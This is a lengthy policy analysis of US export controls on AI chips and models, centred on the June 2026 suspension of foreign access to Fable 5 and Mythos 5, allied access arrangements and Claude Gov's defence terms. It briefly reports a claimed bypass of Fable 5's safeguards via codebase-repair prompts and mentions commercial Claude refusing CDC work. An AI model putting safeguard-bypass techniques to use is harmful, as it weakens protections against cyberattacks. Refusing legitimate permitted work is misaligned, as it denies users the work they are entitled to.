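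The countries in the middle tier still had reason to object to the diffusion rule. It put ten EU members in the top tier and 17 in the middle, even though goods move between EU countries without customs checks. Germany could buy freely while Poland, which is also a NATO ally, had a cap. Poland's government could double its cap by giving assurances, and a large Polish company could apply for national status. These options addressed the size of the limits but not the decision to split the EU. If chips could reach China through Poland, smugglers could get around Poland's cap by bringing them in from Germany. A longer list of allies would have fixed the problem while keeping the tiers.

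Other middle-group governments disliked depending on Washington for a basic input to their economies, and that objection applies at least as much to negotiated access. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates can offer investment and cheap energy in return for chips. Kenya can't offer nearly as much and would probably have done better under the diffusion rule, which gave every middle-group country the same 790 million TPP without negotiation.

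Chipmakers complained about lost sales, red tape and the risk that customers would turn to Huawei. The complaint about red tape is hard to dispute, since BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) runs to about 48,600 words. The other two complaints are weaker while demand for advanced chips exceeds supply, because Nvidia can sell American customers the chips it can't sell to Indian ones, and Huawei has struggled to make enough chips even for China. If supply caught up with demand, caps would reduce American companies' revenue, some of which pays for research. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* makes a similar argument about newer bills in Congress, which it says would probably limit AI development in the United States as well as abroad.

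Negotiation has advantages. Officials can match the security conditions to the buyer, ask for something in return, and respond quickly when they find that chips are being smuggled out of a country. A published limit can't adapt in the same way, and smugglers can split their purchases to stay under it. Under the diffusion rule's limit for small buyers, 83 front companies could have bought 140,000 H100s in a year while complying on paper.

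But case-by-case bargaining makes the same officials responsible for attracting investment, keeping peace with China and catching smugglers, so they can face strong pressure to overlook problems. Under fixed tiers, an official who wants to favour a buyer has to break a published rule. If the Commerce Secretary held back to avoid a quarrel with China, as Trump suggested, the Megaspeed case is the best argument for fixed rules, although someone would still have had to enforce them.

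The November rule uses parts of both approaches. It names the five countries and gives diversion as the reason, which is a better basis for a tier than a general judgement about which countries are close allies. BIS also warns countries that tolerate evasion that they may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. But the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so no unlisted government can be sure of staying off it. The threat would be more effective if countries had a clear way to get the restrictions lifted. Malaysia, for example, would have more reason to inspect its data centres if it knew that two years of clean inspections and working location checks would end the licence requirement.

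## Export controls applied to models and to foreign nationals

The licensing rules for chips were written for products that leave the country. When a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract, the model stays on its provider's servers, and only the question and the answer cross the border. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department nevertheless used export law to cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had never applied export controls to the use of an AI model before. The order lasted 18 days and no court ruled on it, so it is still unsettled whether export law covers this kind of use.

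### Whether a prompt and an answer are an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, cover intangible exports as well as goods. Emailing controlled software to a customer abroad is an export, and so is sending "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS does not consider hosting software an export as long as foreign users cannot download the software or receive code, a software licence key or controlled technology. The Toronto lawyer's use of Fable 5 appears to meet all these conditions.

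A model's weights are easier to fit into export law because they can be sent to someone. The diffusion rule of January 2025 created a control category for them, 4E091, which covered closed models above a compute threshold. The government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule deleted the category, as Morrison Foerster notes. Even in force, 4E091 would not have affected the lawyer, who never receives the weights.

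Export law can also apply when nothing leaves the country, but the deemed-export rule covers only a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. The essay says it would be "a considerable stretch" to treat a chat with a hosted model as a release of the model. The Commerce Department could argue that hosted access is a deemed export because customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. That argument is weak because the rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

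Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that export controls may also apply to some of a model's answers, for example if they contain the information needed to develop cyberattack tools that the regulations cover. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the June letter concerned the models and did not mention particular answers. The table shows how the controls probably apply to each kind of access.

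| What a foreign person gets | Example | Is it an export under current rules? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights abroad | A developer sends its weights to a data centre in Frankfurt | Yes |
| Access to the weights inside the United States | An engineer on a temporary visa works with them in San Francisco | Probably, as a deemed export |
| An answer containing controlled information | The model explains how to build an item that the regulations cover | Arguably, but only that answer |
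| Ordinary use of a hosted model | The lawyer in Toronto gets a summary | Doubtful, given BIS's earlier opinions |

### The letter of 12 June

BIS usually publishes changes to its rules, often with a period for comment. It can act faster by sending one company a private is-informed letter, which requires a licence for specified exports and takes effect at once. BIS used such letters in 2025 to restrict some of Nvidia's sales to China.

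Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and addressed to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday, three days after launching the two models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, quotes the letter as requiring an "individually-validated license" for any export, re-export or transfer within a country "until further notice". The requirement also covered deemed exports, and Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply.

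Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* identifies the two legal powers that Lutnick cited. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence user. The second power covers a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. He also did not explain how military intelligence might use the models.

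Commerce didn't publish the letter when it sent it, so for several days outsiders relied on Anthropic's description. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

### Why a ban on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone

American citizens could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic cut off their access too because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It kept its other models available.

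A hypothetical example shows how much the deadline mattered. Suppose Anthropic had asked 100 million users for a passport, and software had settled all but 2% of the cases. At five minutes each, reviewing the remaining two million would take about 167,000 hours. About 83 full-time reviewers could do that in a year, but finishing in the 90 minutes that Anthropic reportedly had would have required about 111,000.

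Anthropic could also have argued that it needed a licence only for people who handled the weights. The letter covered "sending or taking" the models out of the country and releasing them to foreigners inside it, and under BIS's earlier opinions, ordinary use of a hosted model counts as neither. But Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties by relying on that reading, and officials plainly wanted foreign users cut off. Few companies would take that risk, so such a letter is powerful even when its legal basis is doubtful.

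### The government's case and Anthropic's case

The administration described the order as a last resort. An official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said in remarks reported by Rozenshtein that a trusted partner of both sides had shown a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, and said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The restriction was to last only until the government had strengthened the defences of its own national security systems, which the official who spoke to Axios thought might take a few weeks.

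It makes sense to act quickly in such a case, since a provider can restore access later but can't take back an exploit. Anthropic's own statements also supported the argument for acting. It had called Mythos too dangerous for general release and said that Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards, so a hole in those safeguards was serious. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

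Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Government testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. After the dispute, Anthropic said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

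The company wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. Heal Security reports that over 80 people in the security industry, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic's case on the severity of the bypass is better documented than the government's, partly because the government never published its assessment. At a House hearing in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had caused the order. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". If the government found more in that evaluation than Anthropic saw, the order would be easier to defend.

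The remedy is harder to defend on either account. A bypass that let people use Fable 5 as a weapon would also have worked for an American criminal, but the order's terms left Americans with access. Officials probably chose export law because it was the fastest compulsory power they had, but it made them restrict access by nationality when the problem was a flaw in the safeguards.

### From a ban on foreigners to a list of companies

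Lutnick eased the order in a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex or to their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees could use the model. The order still covered Fable 5, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that every organisation on the list was American.

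Access now depended on a user's employer instead of her nationality. On 12 June, a Canadian analyst at an American bank lost access because of her passport. Two weeks later she could regain it without a passport check if her employer was on the list. Officials in effect trusted the employer to know its staff.

The public model stayed offline longer than the one without hacking safeguards. This makes more sense if the decision depended on who the customers were rather than on what the models could do. Commerce could assess a short list of large organisations in two weeks, but not everyone with a Fable 5 account.

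Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, in a 30 June letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait while Anthropic negotiated with the government over expanding access to Mythos 5.

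### What the authority can reach

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind BIS's regulations. It asked the judge to vacate the order but dropped the case once Anthropic's foreign customers regained access, so the judge did not decide whether hosted access is an export.

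Lawyers disagree about how well the government's legal case would have held up. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible on its face but thought it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, is more favorable to the government. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* stresses that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That argument supports control over the weights, but it does less to show that a customer who never receives them has received an export.

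The Harvard Law Review essay also raises a defence for Anthropic. The regulations exempt software that a company has already disseminated widely, and Fable 5 was available to the public. This defence is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's best argument, that users of a hosted model receive no software, because in that case the company has not disseminated any.

The Treasury's sanctions powers are another possible basis, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But the statute that grants those powers exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

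Congress's actions suggest that BIS's existing power over remote access is limited. Rozenshtein takes the House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that members thought BIS lacked that power. The sponsors of the Senate version wrote in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) that the Export Control Reform Act does not explicitly address remote access. This evidence is not decisive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

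In its chip rule of November 2026, BIS also did not address whether a foreigner's use of a hosted model is an export.

Kessler nonetheless told the House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that bypasses the review process in the June executive order, S&P Global reports. He also confirmed that no other department had to approve the letter, although State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

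HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) concludes from the episode that negotiating with officials may work better than suing them. That is probably sound advice for one company, but if every company follows it, the government can keep using a power that no judge has examined.

### What nationality does and doesn't sort

The order first affected people inside American companies. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign employees from a model's weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the model. Kahn reports that the critic Gary Marcus expected such treatment to persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. Their return could help China build the capabilities the rule was meant to keep from it.

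BIS's regulations do not count lawful permanent residents (green-card holders) as foreign, so a French engineer with a green card could have kept access while a French colleague on a work visa lost it. Yet Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national", and press reports said it covered the company's "non-citizen" staff, a term that includes green-card holders. A company following those descriptions would have cut off people whom the regulations treat as American.

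The regulations treat a company as foreign if it is not incorporated in the United States. A Chinese firm's Delaware subsidiary therefore counts as American, although its foreign staff do not. BIS's November chip rule avoids this by looking at where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

Foreign nationals are hardest to identify when they reach a model through a reseller. Suppose a Texas software company buys access to Fable 5 through Amazon and builds a sales assistant on it, and a Brazilian contractor in Houston uses the assistant. Anthropic sees traffic from Amazon, Amazon sees an American customer, and only the software company might know about the contractor. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that compliance could extend to every internal tool or autonomous agent that passes requests to a controlled model. Some of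 those tools switch to the newest model automatically, so a company could start using a controlled model without deciding to.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. The order excluded British hospital staff along with Russian spies, but it did not exclude Americans who sell exploits. Dean Ball, who worked briefly in the Trump administration, found it "cartoonish" that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar Britain from American models.

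### What a workable nationality tier would need

Restricting access by nationality is most realistic for a small restricted product. Glasswing had about 200 member organisations in June, and Anthropic had already vetted them, so asking each one to record its users' citizenship would be a small extra step. Applying the same rule to Fable 5 would mean asking the general public for identity papers, and many users could switch to another provider. HSF Kramer reports that after the June order Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship and nationality data. This would make a narrower cut-off easier next time.

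The rule would also have to name the countries that worry officials, as the power Lutnick cited already does. Limiting the tier to those countries would exempt most foreign users and avoid most of the diplomatic damage. Employers could then vouch for their staff, as the annex of 26 June allowed. Security would then depend more on the employers' own checks, which a hostile government can defeat by recruiting an employee whose papers are in order.

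Resellers would need to pass on a verified user category with each request, but not necessarily the person's identity. For automated agents, the rule would have to specify whose nationality counts: the person who gave the instruction, the company that runs the agent or the account owner. Nobody had to settle this in June because Anthropic switched the models off.

A developer would also need at least 90 days to check a large customer base, which is how long BIS gave data centre operators to get a licence under its November rule. In an emergency, officials could order a full suspension for a few days and then require companies to sort their customers by nationality. That would be more honest than a ban on foreigners that no company can carry out overnight.

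Finally, Congress would have to decide whether BIS may license hosted access to a model. If the Senate's narrower version of the Remote Access Security Act becomes law, BIS could license a foreign company's use of rented chips but still have no clear authority over that company's use of Fable 5.

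## Access for allied governments and companies

The June 2026 directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made no exception for allies, and the US government has published no rule since then on which models an ally may use. Allied governments and companies get restricted AI through separate arrangements, mostly with the developers.

### How allies get restricted models

| Channel | Example | What the ally gets | What can interrupt it |
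|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by a national institute | The UK's AI Security Institute | A model to evaluate, usually before release | The developer's choice, or a request from Washington |
| Briefings for intelligence allies | OpenAI's talks with the Five Eyes | A chance to be vetted for a defensive model | The same, or an export order |
| A company's offer to a government | Mythos 5 for the EU's cybersecurity agency | Use of the model for defence | The same, or an export order |
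| A state programme | The American AI Exports Program | Chips, data centres, models and applications, with US finance | Export controls |

OpenAI's talks with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) are the closest AI access has come to following an existing grouping of allies. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI briefed the members on GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defensive work. Reuters reported that the briefings were meant to get members vetted and signed up. Starting with governments that already protect each other's secrets probably saves a developer some vetting. But the group excludes France, Germany and Japan, and membership did not stop Britain from losing access to a model in September.

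The American AI Exports Program is closer to export finance than to vetted access. Under the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), groups of companies can propose packages for particular countries or regions. Each package must include chips and data centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as healthcare or farming. The Commerce Secretary chooses among the proposals after consulting other departments, and the selected packages get priority for federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance.

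A package still has to comply with export controls, so the programme doesn't entitle a buyer to a restricted model. If the US government later cut off access to the models, a buyer that owned its data centre would still have the chips and could run Chinese open-weight models on them. That would defeat one of the order's stated aims, to reduce dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

Joining Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, has not brought access to frontier models. The EU and several European governments joined in late June 2026, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, while the United States was still restricting their access to those models.

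### Britain's AI Security Institute

Since 2023, leading developers have voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute test models before release. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access. According to the Financial Times, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic didn't explain the decision. Its announcement limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations", wording that would also exclude the foreign members of Project Glasswing.

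A likely explanation emerged on 24 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The request therefore put American testing first but did not rule out British testing. British testers can still test a model before its release if American testers finish early enough. That may be what happened with GPT-6 Astra, which the institute tested before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

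The administration soon dropped the request. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. Narayan was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He had good reason to be cautious, because officials made and withdrew the request without publishing a rule and could make it again before any launch.

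### The European Union and Mythos

The EU mainly wanted access to Mythos for its defenders. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They asked for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to be given access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. By contrast, IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks, wrote to the Commission offering access and began contacting member states.

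In late May, European Commission officials went to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. That weekend the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which would make it the first EU agency to do so, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that ENISA could not use the model until the EU had set up security safeguards. According to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the two sides were also discussing how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. They were still negotiating when the US directive arrived on 12 June, so ENISA probably lost its place that day without having used the model.

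The United States lifted the directive on 30 June, but the Commission did not confirm until 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 (AFP, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). That was 101 days after Bloomberg reported the offer, and the directive was in force for 18 of them. Washington was probably responsible for more than those 18 days of delay, because Anthropic was still negotiating with US officials over foreign access after the directive ended. Anthropic and the EU also took months to agree on terms, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which had been out for nine days by the time it got Mythos 5, and it is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence.

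OpenAI gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its launch on 3 September. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because Astra, unlike Mythos, was meant for general sale. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which safeguards apply to ENISA's version of Mythos 5, so outsiders can't tell how much of the model's ability ENISA can use.

Since 2 August the European Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act against makers of the most advanced models. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the Commission's powers to request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce risk, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission can also ask a company to withdraw a model from the market. None of these powers gives a European grid operator the right to use Mythos for defence,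 and withdrawing a model would leave European defenders without it.

The Action Plan, published in July, says that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine whether Europeans can get frontier capabilities. Its main remedy is a European Blueprint for structured access, due by the end of 2026. The Blueprint should set criteria and security conditions for each kind of recipient, such as national authorities, infrastructure operators and researchers. It should also set out what EU bodies will do if a company or a foreign government withdraws a model.

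The Record notes that the plan has no legal force, so American developers could ignore the Blueprint. They may still find it useful, since common criteria would spare them from working out separate terms with each member state. The contingency measures could be more valuable, because the EU can carry them out without the agreement of the US government or American developers.

ENISA and the Commission's research centre are also building a secure platform, due by the end of 2026, where European organisations can test AI for cyber defence. Participants must pay their own costs and bring their own access to a model, so the platform won't help organisations that developers have refused access.

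### What became of the G7 scheme

Three days after the June directive, Group of Seven (G7) leaders met in Evian-les-Bains, France. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* reports that at the opening dinner they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with US representatives, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The partners could be countries or companies. If France were a partner, French officials could decide which hospitals and power companies used the models, and the US government would have to trust their vetting. If the partners were companies, the US government could vet each one itself.

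President Macron then led talks with G7 leaders and technology executives, and said he expected progress on access in the coming weeks (Reuters, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, 2026). In a joint statement, the G7 leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (iTnews, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). RUSI judged that the summit produced nothing conclusive.

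There is no public sign that the scheme started. Nine days after the summit, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, all American. The separate list of trusted partners under the June executive order is secret, so it may include foreign bodies, but none is publicly known to be on it. NATO and ENISA have places in Project Glasswing, but that is Anthropic's programme.

### What makes allies harder to supply

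Allied governments usually share the software flaws they find. If ENISA finds a flaw in software that hospitals use to store patient records, it has to tell the software's maker and may need to warn authorities in 27 countries. Each person who learns of the flaw before the maker repairs it could leak it. An American bank, by contrast, can fix a flaw in its own code without telling anyone outside the bank.

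Axios reports that the White House's framework covers confidentiality, insider risk and nondisclosure. Because the framework is unpublished, an allied agency can't check whether its own laws would let it comply. A European ministry that uses Mythos to scan its code also has to send that code to Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic keeps the traffic for 30 days by default. This helps explain the EU's interest in Anthropic's access to its systems.

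Some allies also regulate the companies they want help from. RUSI finds that developers are reluctant to give models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. ENISA, which doesn't enforce the AI Act, may be an easier partner. After the directive ended, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Axios that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" in a planned technology dialogue with Washington. Britain faces similar pressure over its online speech laws. The Next Web quotes the American lawyer Preston Byrne suggesting that Britain might get American software earlier if it restricted online speech less.

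A supplier can also use access to a hosted model as leverage, because it can end that access overnight. Axios describes the restrictions as part of President Trump's transactional approach to alliances and says the Commerce Department can withdraw access. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

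I know of no public evidence that US officials have demanded a specific concession in return for access to a model. They may not need to, since European officials deciding whether to fine an American developer have already seen how quickly access can end.

### Protecting the lead or the common defence

One argument for narrow access is that America's lead in AI is a security asset. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks Washington increasingly sees it that way, The Next Web reports. On this view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious". Each new recipient also adds accounts that a spy could take over, and American officials are responsible first for American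 networks.

Critics reply that networks cross borders. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued at the G7 that "we use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Suppose a bank in Frankfurt and a bank in New York run the same payment software. Attackers who get into the Frankfurt bank through an unpatched flaw can try the same flaw in New York, and can also send fraudulent payments from an account that the New York bank trusts.

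Chatham House adds that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a global crisis, such as a financial crash involving AI. The US government's own warnings support this. In June it and its Five Eyes partners warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). Three months later, US officials were asking developers to make one of those partners wait for new models.

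The argument for giving Americans access first is strongest for models that defenders use to find flaws, since someone has to start repairing first. It is much weaker for testing, because British testers can examine a model on the developer's servers without receiving its weights, and the problems they find affect American customers too. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called withholding Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, the US lost some of the best available testing of its own companies' products.

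One proposed remedy is to make testing compulsory. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". In September, a British law requiring tests would have forced Anthropic to share what Washington was asking it to hold back. Anthropic could have avoided the conflict by not selling the model in Britain, but that would have hurt British defenders.

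Reliable access may matter more than early access. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* concludes that AI tools help defenders greatly only if access is reliable and uninterrupted. A ministry that loses a model during an attack could be worse off than one that never had it. RUSI notes that after President Trump announced new tariffs in April 2025, Microsoft promised Europeans it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. Anthropic publicly objected to the June directive but complied the same day.

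### What excluded allies do instead

Some countries are building their own models. RUSI reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February 2026. SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, Sarvam in South Asia and Falcon in the Gulf are similar efforts.

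RUSI doubts that such projects can bring full independence, and they are unlikely to soon replace Mythos for finding software flaws. They also need advanced chips, which Washington controls as well. The European Commission acknowledges that catching up will be expensive and calls for urgent, large investment in Europe's own frontier models.

Chinese open-weight models are quicker to adopt. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America, according to RUSI. A government that lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June has an obvious reason to want a model it can keep. US restrictions may therefore help China win customers in the countries that the export programme is meant to attract.

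Smaller countries can also work together. Chatham House urged governments to use the United Nations' dialogue on AI governance in July as a basis for cooperation among regions and middle powers, including on building AI with limited resources. The EU's plan to explore buying access jointly is a modest version of this. A developer would risk much more revenue by refusing the whole bloc than by refusing one small country. Joint buying wouldn't help against an order from Washington, though, because an American company has to obey it however large the customer is.

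Most allies will probably combine these approaches. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI developer Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where possible, and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells to governments that want an alternative to American models, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

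## Terms for defence, intelligence and classified use

An allied ministry that uses Mythos 5 sends its code to Anthropic's servers and can lose the model overnight. American defence and intelligence agencies buy AI on nearly opposite terms. Their models can run on networks that the developer can't monitor, refuse fewer requests and be impossible for the supplier to switch off. A contract or a classified directive sets the limits on use, and much of the public law on AI does not apply.

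Users with broader permissions may still have less capable models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to close "the capability gap" between the AI that the public can buy and the AI that national security staff can use. The public may get a new model on launch day, while an intelligence analyst has to wait until the government has tested and approved it.

### From the developer to a classified network

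The best-documented government model is Claude Gov, which the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) has used since March 2025. Anthropic had to describe it in a lawsuit against the department, and Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) explains how it works.

Anthropic modifies its model for classified work. When it announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the model refuses less often when handling classified material and is better at intelligence documents and important foreign languages. The commercial model's refusals can interfere with official work. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

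Anthropic also loosens the safeguards around the model and the policy on what customers may do with it.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time safeguards | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene |
| Who sees the results | Anthropic | Not Anthropic |
| Usage policy | The full list of restrictions | Allows foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection; bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
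| Can Anthropic switch it off? | Yes | No |

Anthropic then gives the model to the department or to a prime contractor. Cloud providers and the department test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with people's answers and with a baseline for the model. Anthropic answers questions but does not run or supervise the tests. Anthropic had to pass an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret facility clearance.

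The model does not change once it is in use. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software and has to train a replacement, which goes through testing again. Anthropic also can't read the department's prompts. It therefore gives up the control that structured access normally leaves with the developer.

Suppose an officer asks Claude Gov to list the Americans who attended a protest. The model might refuse because of its training. If it answers, the software may record a high risk score, but nobody at Anthropic will see it. The officer's superiors can stop the work, but Anthropic could object only if it heard about the list some other way. Even then, it would have the same remedies as any supplier whose customer has broken a contract, because the usage policy is, in Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit".

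### Which public rules stop applying

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Union had little room to regulate it. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, a company that sells one image-analysis system to both an army and a police force has to follow the Act, although the army's own use stays exempt. A separate version made only for the army is outside the Act.

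The United States had a public list of forbidden uses for less than two years. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 applied mainly to the government rather than to companies, as AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a catalogue of AI policy, notes. A framework published with it barred agencies from using AI to:

- track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights;
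- infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained, accountable staff;
- remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced the memorandum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds it and its "associated guidance", which would include the list. The new directive forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". EPIC, a privacy group, dismisses the directive's civil-liberties language as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

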